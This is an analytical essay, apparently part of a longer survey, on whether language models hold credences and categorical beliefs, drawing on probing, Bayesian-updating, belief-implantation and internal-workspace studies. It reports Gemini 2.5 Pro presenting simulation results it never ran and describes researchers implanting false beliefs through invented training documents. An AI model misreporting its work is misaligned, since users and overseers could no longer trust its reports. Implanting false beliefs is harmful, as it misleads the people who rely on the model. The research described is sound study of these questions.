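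Coherence requires a probe's readings to fit together. A probe that finds strong belief in "the cup is to the right of the dog" should also find it in "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should work on sentences joined by "and" or containing "not". The invented probe that gave 0.90 to Canberra's being the capital and 0.60 to its not being the capital does badly by this standard. In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained a probe to give consistent readings without labeling any sentences as true or false. But what most Westerners believe may be nearly as consistent as what is true, so a probe trained this way could track common Western belief instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method also failed when they reworded sentences with negations.

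Uniformity requires one way of reading the model to work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that truth seemed to correspond to different patterns of activity for positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein call weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that the standard is partly practical. A model might represent truth differently for each subject, but researchers could not then read its beliefs about a subject without first training a probe on it.

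Use, the standard most closely connected with action, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces its output, as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model picks the umbrella, and researchers then alter its internal activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If it now picks the newspaper, the altered state was guiding its choice. Marks and Tegmark used interventions of this kind on simple true-or-false questions, but no comprehensive tests across different tasks existed when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote.

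A state that met all four standards would be better evidence of belief than the other three measures provide, because it would play part of a belief's role in the model. The probes of 2022 to 2024 fell well short of those standards. Their readings also may not be credences. A reading of 0.90 may reflect how well the classifier can separate two groups of sentences rather than how sure the model is about Canberra.

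### Whether models ought to be coherent

A person whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.15 has made a mistake, because they should add up to 1. A language model with the same numbers has made a mistake only if that standard applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of a standard of reasoning that applies to you, from being arational, which means that no such standard applies, as with a toaster.

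Their argument depends on what beliefs are for. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state succeeds if it helps to predict the text, and a false picture of the world might do that best. So even if the model's states represent the world, they conclude, those states are not beliefs. The training text also contains many contradictions, so a model that learned it perfectly would give inconsistent answers.

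Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, the model's states come to serve truth as well as prediction, and Hofweber and colleagues think these states can then be beliefs. Training on text chosen for its truth could have the same effect, as could connecting a model to the world through a camera. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward answers they believe to be true, which is not quite the same as rewarding true answers.

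Once a model aims at truth, they argue, its credences should obey the rules of probability. They rely on an argument published by James Joyce in 1998. One way to score credences is to take the distance of each from the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, square it and add up the results. Lower scores are better. With credences of 0.80 and 0.35, the score is:

- 0.20² + 0.35² = 0.1625 if Canberra is the capital
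- 0.80² + 0.65² = 1.0625 if it is not

If the model lowered both credences by 0.075, to 0.725 and 0.275, they would add up to 1. The scores would then be about 0.151 and 1.051, so the model would do better whatever the truth about Canberra. Joyce proved that any credences that break the rules can be replaced by coherent ones that score better in every case.

This gives a model that aims at truth a good reason to be coherent, but its incoherent answers are hard to interpret. Its early training rewarded it for matching contradictory text, so an incoherent answer may reflect success at that earlier task rather than a failure to aim at truth. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control.

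They do not think that rational standards for changing one's mind apply to models yet. Bayes' rule specifies how a believer should respond to evidence, and they find it unclear what counts as evidence for a model. Editing a model changes its beliefs from outside, much as a blow to the head might change a person's. But they count what other people tell us as evidence, and a user's message to a model seems rather similar. At least within a conversation, one can check whether a model's probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.

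### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

The idea that language models update their probabilities by Bayes' rule goes back to work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without being retrained. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Australia:", for instance, it continues with a capital. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Xie and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes behaves as if it used Bayes' rule to infer which process had produced the examples. Experiments with small models on artificial text agreed with this. The result does not show that a model responds to ordinary English in the same way.

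Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of Bayes' rule called the martingale property. Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and gives patient 51 a 0.6 chance of recovery. It now invents a result for patient 51 and predicts patient 52. If it invents a recovery, its prediction might rise to 0.62, and if it invents a failure, its prediction might fall to 0.57. On average, the prediction should not move:

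0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 0.60

An invented patient provides no new information, so a model whose average prediction rose to 0.64 would be learning from its own inventions. Falck and colleagues ran three artificial experiments on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when the models invented short sequences, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) warns that studies that use only a model's sampled answers can mistake effects of the sampling for changes in what the model believes.

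Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, avoided sampling by reading token probabilities directly. They tested models from five families, with up to about 14 billion adjustable parameters, that had no training beyond predicting text. In one example, the input discusses literature and ends with "My favourite author is", and the model can continue with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. Adding the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" should shift the odds. Bayes' rule determines by how much:

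new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the added sentence is for an admirer of Austen than for an admirer of Shakespeare. Imran and colleagues got all three quantities from the model and compared the expected shift with the actual one, on a logarithmic scale, in 6,460 cases. Among the models whose figures they list, the correlation between the two shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model, and it generally rose with size. But all the models changed their odds too little. The slopes ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be correct, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten typically multiplied them by only two or three.

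These probabilities concern what an imagined speaker will write next, and they are hard to see as the model's opinion about anything. Imran and colleagues themselves doubt that token probabilities are a good guide to the beliefs a model would act on. By Hofweber and colleagues' standard, models trained only to predict text would have no beliefs to revise.

Other researchers asked assistant models to state probabilities in words. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated, with GPT-4o and Claude, experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. Both models' answers were fairly close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one of the experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires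 certainty for any nonzero prior, so an answer close to 100% will seem correct even if the model has not weighed the evidence and the prior. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' answers correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, but every model deviated from Bayes' rule, even when instructed to follow it.

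Filbry and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests, because they varied whether the models could reason in writing before answering. In a version of twenty questions with 40 target animals, they checked whether each model's probabilities followed from its own judgements about single questions and answers. They also invented five worlds, each with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave the models every probability needed to calculate the answer. Five models, including Phi-4 and versions of Qwen and Gemma, had to give their probabilities without reasoning, and all of them soon departed from Bayes' rule in both tasks. By the end they gave the right animal or protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian would have.

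Three of the five models could reason in writing, and when they did, they got the simpler protein problems almost exactly right. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent over ten questions about animals. A harder version of the protein task cannot be solved exactly on paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it could not run one, it sometimes reported results as if it had. When given a programming tool, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

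This does not establish that the models have credences that follow Bayes' rule. A student who works through Bayes' theorem on paper shows that she knows the theorem, but her expectations may not follow it when she is not calculating. Frankish's theory places the roughly Bayesian part of the mind below explicit reasoning, but in these experiments the models came closest to Bayes' rule when they reasoned explicitly. Their performance without explicit reasoning is more relevant to the comparison, and it was poor. However, the models had to state exact numbers immediately, which most people could not do either. Ana's credence in rain shows in how she packs, though she might be very bad at estimating it as a number. The failures are therefore only weak evidence that models lack graded states that approximately follow Bayes' rule.

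### From a graded state to a degree of belief

A fuel gauge has graded states that carry information about the tank, but nobody thinks it has degrees of belief. Ana's confidence that it will rain differs from the gauge's reading because it is about rain however anyone words the question, changes when the sky darkens, and guides many different choices, depending on what she wants.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probabilities guide its decisions. They gave descriptions of patients to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The four diagnostic tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 cases in each. A model stated the probability that a patient had the condition in one conversation, and decided in a separate conversation whether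 to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. The test did not require knowing what the models valued, so it avoids Herrmann and Levinstein's problem with bets.

If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect all the information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model states 0.3 for 100 patients, diagnoses the condition in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 25 of the first group turn out to be ill and only 5 of the second, the decisions drew on information that was not reflected in the stated probability. All 16 combinations of model and task showed some effect of this kind, though it was often small. Compared with using the stated probability alone, using the decision as well reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama.

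Decisions should also move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. Another six were compatible with a weaker version of this requirement, and the last, Llama on the fever task, failed even that. Coherence also requires a patient's overall probability of illness to equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of some further fact, weighted by how likely each value is. The models often broke this rule, and those whose probabilities best fitted their decisions were not always the most coherent.

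So the strongest models' stated probabilities are fairly good summaries of what guides their decisions. Of the three claims that "Bayesian" can cover, this supports only part of the as-if claim. As Yamin and colleagues say, passing their tests would show only that a model acts like some roughly rational agent with those beliefs, and a sophisticated deceiver could also pass them.

The evidence is weakest on whether the same state is at work in different situations. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 about related future events. When they put each question in a separate conversation, for almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. The models could evidently apply the rules when the conversation included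 their earlier answers, but nothing kept their answers consistent across separate conversations.

Consistent answers within a conversation do not settle whether a model's probabilities are degrees of belief either. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the model secretly chooses an item and answers questions about it. The answers can all be consistent with one another even if the item that the model's internal state favours changes during the game.

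A better test would copy the one for Ana. Researchers could estimate a model's credence in rain from what it recommends packing, estimate what it values from its decisions about other matters, and then predict whether it will move a picnic indoors in a fresh conversation. If such predictions succeeded across many subjects and wordings, and altering a single internal state changed all the decisions together, there would be little reason not to say that the model has degrees of belief. Existing results cover only parts of this test. They support using some models' stated probabilities to predict their decisions, but they don't support calling the probability a model assigns to a word a credence.

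## Whether a language model can hold a categorical belief

A language model might hold categorical beliefs even if none of its probabilities is a credence, because Frankish's argument leaves open whether something other than graded states could realise such beliefs. In his 2024 essay, Frankish concluded that language models have a great many beliefs but only one desire, and that they lack most of what makes explicit reasoning useful to a person.

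### The Balzac test

Some philosophers think a belief is an internal state that represents the world and takes part in reasoning. Frankish calls such theories deep. Shallow theories treat a belief as a disposition of the whole system, rather like a character trait. Frankish adopts a shallow theory for language models, partly because people assume nothing about how brains work when they talk about beliefs in everyday life, and partly to give the models the benefit of the doubt.

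His version comes from Dennett. A system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief, and no other practical method predicts it as well. We should ascribe no more to the system than the predictions require. For example, a thermostat doesn't believe that the room is too hot, because it can't tell a room from anything else.

Frankish asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, where Honoré de Balzac got married. The question alludes to Dennett's example of an opinion, the line about Balzac in *Three Sisters*. ChatGPT named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Asked further questions, it said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a woman called Sally should go there if she wanted to see where Balzac, her favourite author, had married. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted the gist of these answers without ascribing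 to the model a belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. If we knew only that it was designed to chat, we could predict that it would answer suitably, but not what it would say.

But somebody who looked Balzac up could have made the same predictions by assuming that the model repeats well-documented facts. Its mistakes would be a better test. On another trial, ChatGPT said that Balzac married in Paris. If it had gone on to place the bride in Paris and send Sally there, somebody could have predicted those answers by attributing to it the false belief that Balzac married in Paris, but not by looking him up.

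Even then, the test would not distinguish a categorical belief from a high credence, since either could lead Sally to go to Paris. The test also concerns an early system that could only produce text, which matters for the rest of Frankish's argument.

### The chat game

A belief explains an action only together with a desire. People usually say things to achieve something, such as warning a friend or persuading a customer. Frankish sees no reason to think a language model wants to warn or persuade anybody. People want to communicate because they are social creatures who need one another's help, whereas a model has no needs.

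Frankish compares the model to a chess computer. To predict the computer's moves, we have to treat it as wanting something, and the simplest suggestion is that it wants to play chess, since it doesn't play for fun or to pass the time. Frankish suggests that a language model wants to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, by being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for example by asking for fiction. On this view, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed that "Berdychiv" was a good move, and it was not informing Frankish of anything.

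If we considered only what people say, we could interpret them as playing the chat game too. Frankish answers that people's talk is connected to everything else they do, and that we need a wide range of desires to make sense of it all. So his conclusion depends on the model only talking. He observes in a footnote that the chat game includes no steps from perception into the game or from the game to non-linguistic action.

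Frankish also concludes that language models have the machinery of a supermind but no mind to use it. In people, explicit reasoning is the top level of what he describes as a tower of minds, and it depends on lower levels, the non-conscious abilities that people share with other animals. Language models, in his view, lack those lower levels. A model can write out an argument, but according to Frankish it is imitating human arguments and does nothing further with the conclusion.

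This is hard to reconcile with Frankish's view that ChatGPT has millions of beliefs, since those beliefs are of the same shallow kind as the basic beliefs from which he builds human superbeliefs. To have a superbelief, the model would need a basic belief that it had committed itself to a premise, and a desire to keep that commitment. Frankish allows that a model may want things as a means to playing the chat game well. The game rewards truthful answers, and contradicting oneself is usually a bad move in it, so a good player has a reason to stand by what it has said. By his own standards, then, a language model could have superbeliefs, though they might affect only its conversation.

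### The network and the character

The blog post *A Multi-Level view of LLM Intentionality* (2023) raises a different objection, in reply to a talk in which Frankish presented the idea of the chat game. It starts from John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. On one view, the man and the room are different agents, and only the room understands Chinese. The post argues that a language model is similar. The network may want only to play the chat game, but to play it well it has to take on a character, which may have aims of its own.

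Suppose a language model is playing chess and moves its queen to put the king in check. To predict its next move, we must ask what a player trying to win would do. Frankish ascribes the aim of winning to a dedicated chess computer, so he should also ascribe it to the chess player that a language model simulates. Similarly, if the model plays a therapist, we may have to predict its words by supposing that the therapist wants to help the patient.

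This is a good reply to anyone who identifies beliefs and desires by their use in prediction. One might object that Hamlet's desires also help us follow what he does, even though he doesn't exist and so has none. But Hamlet's lines are already written, while the simulated therapist has to respond to whatever the patient says next.

If the beliefs belong to the character, though, they can last only as long as it does, and the character may vanish when the conversation ends or when the user asks for a different one. The post defends the idea mainly for more capable future models and does not claim that the models of 2023 had such intentions.

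### Four conditions for a commitment

Frankish's account of categorical belief as a premising policy suggests four conditions that a system must meet to have such a belief:

- It registers that it has made the commitment.
- It uses the proposition as a premise in different contexts.
- It is disposed to keep the commitment when something else favours dropping it.
- The commitment guides its actions as well as its words.

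Suppose Ana asks an assistant built on a language model to plan her Saturday, and gives it access to her email and a web browser. It reads a forecast, writes "It will rain on Saturday, so the picnic is off" in its working notes, cancels the picnic table reservation and books a restaurant. The system that Frankish tested could not have done this. Whether the assistant has a categorical belief that it will rain depends on how it got from the forecast to the booking, and on what it would do if circumstances changed.

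### Registering the commitment

A language model processes its own earlier text as part of its input, so the note about rain can influence every later step. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, observe that software-writing agents often write a plan in bullet points and then follow it. Such a plan is at least a record of a commitment.

But the assistant's input also includes Ana's emails, and it has not committed itself to everything in them. The note registers a commitment only if the assistant treats it as settled. One sign of this would be the assistant withdrawing the note and reconsidering the restaurant if a later forecast predicted sunshine. Researchers could also put "It will rain on Saturday" in the assistant's notes in some trials and in an email from Ana's uncle in others, and compare how much the sentence influences the assistant in each place.

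Researchers could repeat the proposed experiment on food additives, in which people see an altered record of what they had made up their minds about. The experiment might fail with a person because she remembers her decision. But if an assistant's notes were its only record of a commitment, changing the notes might change the commitment itself. That would make its commitments easier to study than a person's, but also easier for somebody else to rewrite.

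### Using the premise in different contexts

Some of the best evidence on the second condition comes from experiments in which researchers implanted false claims in models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 24 such claims, ranging from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. They tried three separate methods to make Llama 3.3 70B accept them. One was to write instructions that presented the claim as convincingly as possible, and another was to edit the parts of the network associated with a particular fact. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

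One implanted claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than the correct 350°F. To test whether a model would use the claim without a reminder, Slocum and colleagues asked for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The instructed model and the document-trained model both tended to answer such questions as if the implanted claim were true, except when the claim was absurd. Editing the network to implant a claim worked poorly. Some effects were surprisingly broad. For example, the false law of gravity influenced a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

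So a model can use a claim across very different tasks, as the second condition requires. But the document-trained model never committed itself to the false claim. It acquired the claim through training, much as a person acquires expectations about the weather by living somewhere for years. An implanted claim of this kind therefore resembles a basic belief more than a superbelief, though the experiment cannot show whether the model holds it to a degree.

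The results were also uneven. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A person who did this might have forgotten her physics while calculating and remembered it while editing, or she might be in between believing the law and not believing it, as Schwitzgebel says of Juliet.

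### Whether the written steps do any work

A system uses a premise only if its conclusion depends on that premise. If Ana's assistant would have booked the restaurant whatever it had written about the weather, it did not use its note as a premise. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) contrasts language models with theorem provers, which are programs that derive conclusions by fixed logical rules. We can trust a theorem prover's proofs because each step causes the next in a way that mirrors the logic of the argument. A language model that writes in the style of an argument gives no such guarantee, even if the argument happens to be valid.

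The evidence that written steps matter is stronger for some tasks than for others. Some of the models that Filbry and colleagues tested came close to the correct probabilities only when they reasoned in writing. On such problems, the written steps must usually contribute to the answer, because the model cannot reliably reach it without them.

Written reasoning made much less difference to implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason in writing, to accept six false claims, and told it to think critically about whether its knowledge was reliable. They lengthened its reasoning in several ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling it to think for a simulated working day. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on how often the model endorsed the claims, and beyond that length it mostly repeated itself. In one case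 its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on the implanted 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

The model may have been looking for reasons to support a view it already had. It may also have been using the false claim as a starting point, as people do with what they take for granted, in which case it is unsurprising that more reasoning did not remove the claim. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one written step and letting the model continue. If they replaced "it will rain" with "it will stay dry" in the assistant's notes and the assistant still cancelled the picnic, the note did not affect its decision.

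### Keeping to the premise

When Slocum and colleagues challenged the document-trained models on their false claims, the models maintained most of them, even when told that their training had included something false and asked what they actually believed. They also kept their view through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and they often argued back. They tended to abandon only the more absurd claims.

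The instructed models were much less firm. They used the claims in their work, but often abandoned them in the debate or when challenged and asked for their real opinion. This resembles the way Ally, the lawyer, accepts her client's innocence. The result also suggests that what a model reads in a conversation can shape many of its answers without replacing what it learned in training.

A person committed to a premise should still give it up when the evidence turns against it. Ana should drop "it will rain" if a better forecast predicts a dry day, but not because her friend would rather have a picnic. A model that keeps a false claim despite good arguments against it may therefore not be showing commitment. To test the third condition, researchers would have to give the model a reason other than contrary evidence to abandon its premise. For example, if Ana's restaurant were full, the assistant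 could finish its task more easily by assuming that Saturday would be dry. If it kept the premise in that case but dropped it when the forecast changed, it would be treating the premise much as a person should.

A more general problem is that small changes in the wording of a question can change how a model behaves. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that every conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent that plays chess on Tuesday need not share the aims of the one that wrote a poem on Monday. The other is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes.

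The first reply better supports categorical belief. A commitment that lasts for one conversation can still support reasoning within that conversation, just as a person can make up her mind about something and forget it by the next day. The second reply explains the inconsistency by attributing to the model a motive to break its commitments. An assistant that wanted only to please Ana would give up "it will rain" as soon as she sounded disappointed.

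Neither reply gives the assistant lasting beliefs of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents as starting every session with no memory of earlier ones. However, a system that saves notes and rereads them in later conversations could keep a premise in place for months. The assistant would still have to treat "Ana avoids glutamate" as settled when it found the sentence in its notes, and not merely as one more line of text, so meeting the third condition depends on meeting the first.

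### Acting on the premise

Systems that can use tools have gone a long way towards meeting the fourth condition. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a software-writing agent can divide a large task into smaller ones, change several files, run tests and revise its plan when the tests fail. A natural explanation is that the agent believes the fault lies in a particular file and wants the program to work. Its tools also supply what Frankish thought the chat game lacked, because test results bring information into the conversation and file edits put decisions into effect outside it.

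Goldstein and Levinstein point out that we would not deny beliefs to a human being whose whole life consisted of text-based actions, which suggests that typing can count as action. Some language models also control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can guide a robotic arm to fetch a bag of crisps from a counter.

They nevertheless conclude that it is an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act. One of their reasons is that agents pursue goals that users set. This is a better reason to doubt that agents have desires of their own than to doubt that they have beliefs. An accountant may care about a client's tax return only because the client pays her, but she still believes that two receipts are missing. A second reason, which they take from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, is that an agent's behaviour has several sources, including its original training, later training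 and the user's instructions, and these may not add up to a coherent set of goals. This reason is more serious, because an agent without settled priorities will also lack a settled desire to keep its commitments.

Shanahan was more cautious about belief than Goldstein and Levinstein, though he was writing in 2022 about simpler systems. He imagines a program that correctly answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In his view, the underlying network knows at most that "Burundi" is likely to come next, not where Burundi is. He thinks the whole program is at least the right sort of thing to have beliefs, but he denies that this one has any, because it can't check its words against the world and change its mind if they are wrong.

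He does not rule out that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. He distinguishes the network from the whole system, much as we distinguish a brain from a person, which suggests that we should look for commitments in Ana's assistant, with its notes and tools, rather than in the network alone. An assistant that checks the forecast again on Friday and changes its plans does some of what he requires. He might still doubt that it believes anything in the full sense, because it did not learn its language by living and working among other speakers. That may be a good reason to expect its beliefs to differ from ours, but it is less clear why a system should need to learn language that way to reason from a premise.

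### Whether good answers are evidence enough

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, would think much of this testing unnecessary. They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and infer other mental states using connections we rely on every day. For instance, someone who regularly answers geography questions correctly probably knows some geography, and someone who acts probably has intentions. They conclude that language models have minds much like ours.

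They say that behaviour is only evidence of a mind. If we see Jones over a body with a knife, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. For the same reason, they think we should not be troubled by the mere possibility of something that talks exactly as we do but has no mind. A model's mistakes do not refute their view either, because children also make things up and refuse to answer questions, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

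The strength of evidence depends on what else could have produced it. A man standing over a body with a knife is much less suspicious if he is on a stage. Language models learn from the writing of people who have beliefs, so we should expect them to sound like believers whether or not they are. The connections Cappelen and Dever describe hold for people, but that doesn't show that they hold equally well for a system trained on what people write.

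Evidence from inside a model is better in this respect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes of its internal activity could identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played equally well in games whose opening move was missing from its training data. So a system that learns only to continue a sequence can come to represent what the sequence is about, because doing so helps it predict what comes next. Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world too, but they don't treat representation alone as enough for belief.

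Cappelen and Dever also offer a simple account of how ChatGPT forms beliefs. Training inclines it to say certain things, and it believes them because it is inclined to say them. On this account, the model need not have a separate belief that its words express. But these inclinations come in degrees. If a model has a 0.7 probability of naming Canberra as Australia's capital and a 0.3 probability of naming Sydney, its inclinations alone do not settle which city it believes is the capital.

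A model may settle on an answer by writing it. Once it has written "Canberra", it continues from that word, and the text does not record that the probability was 0.7. This is rather like Frankish's account of how graded states give rise to an all-or-nothing premise, except that the model's word may be selected by chance, while a person does not commit herself to a slip of the tongue. If chance had selected "Sydney", a model that was only continuing the text might go on to recommend Sydney's parliament buildings. A model that could distinguish a slip from a considered answer would correct itself.

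### A workspace for words

Frankish describes language models as having little beneath their sentences except a slender competence with language. Research published by Anthropic in July 2026 makes that description doubtful. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report and use in reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing.

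Gurnee and colleagues found these representations with a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word, it identifies the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. *No Space Like J-Space*, a commentary on the research, reports that the J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at once. It also reports that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene estimates that perhaps six of these are distinct, because many overlap.

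Changing these patterns changes the model's conclusions. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that Claude would normally work out that a spider has eight legs, but it answered "6" when researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude changed the capital, language, continent and currency it named to match. With the J-space suppressed, Claude could still speak fluently and answer simple factual questions, but it could no longer make multi-step inferences. Given a passage in Spanish, it kept writing fluent Spanish but called the language French and attributed the passage to Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.

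These results bear on the second condition because they show that a single internal item can contribute to several different conclusions. They also show that a model reasons in steps it does not write down. Its written reasoning may therefore leave out premises its answer depends on, even if every written step contributes to the answer.

The J-space looks a little like Frankish's supermind. It holds only a few things at a time, its contents are closely tied to words, and it supports reasoning that automatic processing cannot manage alone. But "spider" is a concept, and someone can have spiders in mind without believing anything about them. *No Space Like J-Space* mentions that a model can hold an unrelated concept in mind when told to, which is more like thinking of an elephant on request than making up one's mind. To find a premising policy, researchers would need to find something that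 marked "it will rain on Saturday" as settled, kept it available while the assistant planned the day, and disappeared when the assistant changed its mind. The J-space and the supermind are also at different levels, since the J-space is part of a network's internal workings and the supermind consists of commitments that a person makes and keeps.

### Belief and feeling

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the research as inspired by a theory from neuroscience, the global neuronal workspace, which holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues apply the idea only to what philosophers call access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. They take no position on whether there is anything it feels like to be a language model.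 The Indian Express, in *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden 'thinking' workspace*, reports that Anthropic denied that the findings prove Claude has feelings or is conscious in the way humans are.

Holding a categorical belief would not show that a language model has feelings, because the four conditions for such a belief concern what a system does with a premise and would be the same for a system that felt nothing. Failing them would not show that a model lacks feelings, since a newborn baby can presumably feel hungry but cannot adopt a premise.

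Someone might argue that only a creature capable of pleasure can keep a commitment, because keeping one requires a desire to keep it, and desire requires the capacity for pleasure. Cappelen and Dever reply that people often want things without taking pleasure in them, such as running another 50-kilometre race. They add that if desire did require pleasure, we could conclude that language models feel pleasure, since we have evidence that they have desires. But anyone who found that conclusion incredible could equally doubt that the models have desires. Frankish's shallow theory avoids the problem, because a system could be disposed to keep its commitments whether or not it felt pleasure.

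## How to interpret a language model's statement of belief

Suppose Ana asks an assistant built on a language model about the weekend, and it replies, "I believe it will rain on Saturday." Researchers have also measured how strongly the model favors rain, using a probe or the probabilities of its answers, and got 0.65. A person who sincerely says this sentence may be describing her state of mind, expressing it, or making a commitment. The model's statement might do any of these, or it might only be the kind of thing an assistant usually writes.

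### Four readings and four tests

On the graded-report reading, Ana can learn from the sentence roughly how confident the model is. "I believe" then indicates a confidence of about 0.65, and at 0.95 the model would use firmer words, such as "I'm sure".

On the threshold reading, a language model's statement of belief means only that the model's confidence has passed a certain level, say 0.6. The model would produce the same statement at 0.65 and at 0.95.

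On the commitment reading, when the model writes the sentence, it either adopts rain as a premise or repeats a premise it adopted earlier. Its leaning of 0.65 may help explain why, but the premise itself has no number attached.

On the continuation reading, the model writes the sentence because it fits the conversation or the character the model is playing. The model's leaning towards rain may have made the sentence more probable, but the sentence is not a report of that leaning.

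These readings predict different behaviour. Suppose Ana lets the assistant spend her money on a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. On both the graded-report and the threshold reading, the assistant should act on its confidence of 0.65 and pay up to 65 cents. A model that has committed itself to the claim that it will rain, and gives some weight to keeping its commitments, might pay 70 cents. It should still refuse to pay $700 for a ticket that pays $1,000, because the expected loss of $50 would outweigh the commitment.

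Later, Ana asks whether to book a large indoor table, which she will need only if it rains and her cousins come. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.65 and the cousins' visit 0.8, and the weather does not affect their plans, the probability of both is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. A model that reasons from its graded states should tell her that she is about as likely as not to need the table. If its threshold for stating a belief is 0.6, the model should say it believes that it will rain and that the cousins will come, but not that both will happen. A model that has instead committed itself to both premises should conclude that she will need the table.

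Ana could also ask the question in other words, or tell the assistant to play a cheerful holiday rep who promises everyone sunshine.

| Reading | Offer of a bet | Later need for rain as a premise | Question in other words | Another role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded report | Pays up to about 65 cents for a $1 ticket | Carries the uncertainty into its conclusions | Gives about 65% however Ana asks | May change its tone, but still gives about 65% when it answers in earnest |
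| Threshold | Pays up to about 65 cents | Accepts rain, but not a combination with a probability below 0.6 | Says yes to any question that means "Do you believe it will rain?" | May stop saying "I believe" in a role that demands more certainty |
| Commitment | May pay a little more when the stakes are low, but not when they are high | Treats rain as settled until the evidence turns | Stands by rain, though it may give 65% if Ana asks for the chance | May promise sunshine in play, but returns to rain afterwards |
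| Continuation | Depends on the wording of the offer and on the character | Uses rain if the preceding text makes that likely, and may drop it in a new conversation | May change its answer with the wording | Changes its answer with the role and has no view of its own to return to |

Bets cannot show whether a model's statement of belief reflects its degree of confidence or only that its confidence has passed a threshold. Researchers could test this by giving the model stronger evidence of rain, for example, and checking whether its wording becomes firmer as its measured confidence rises.

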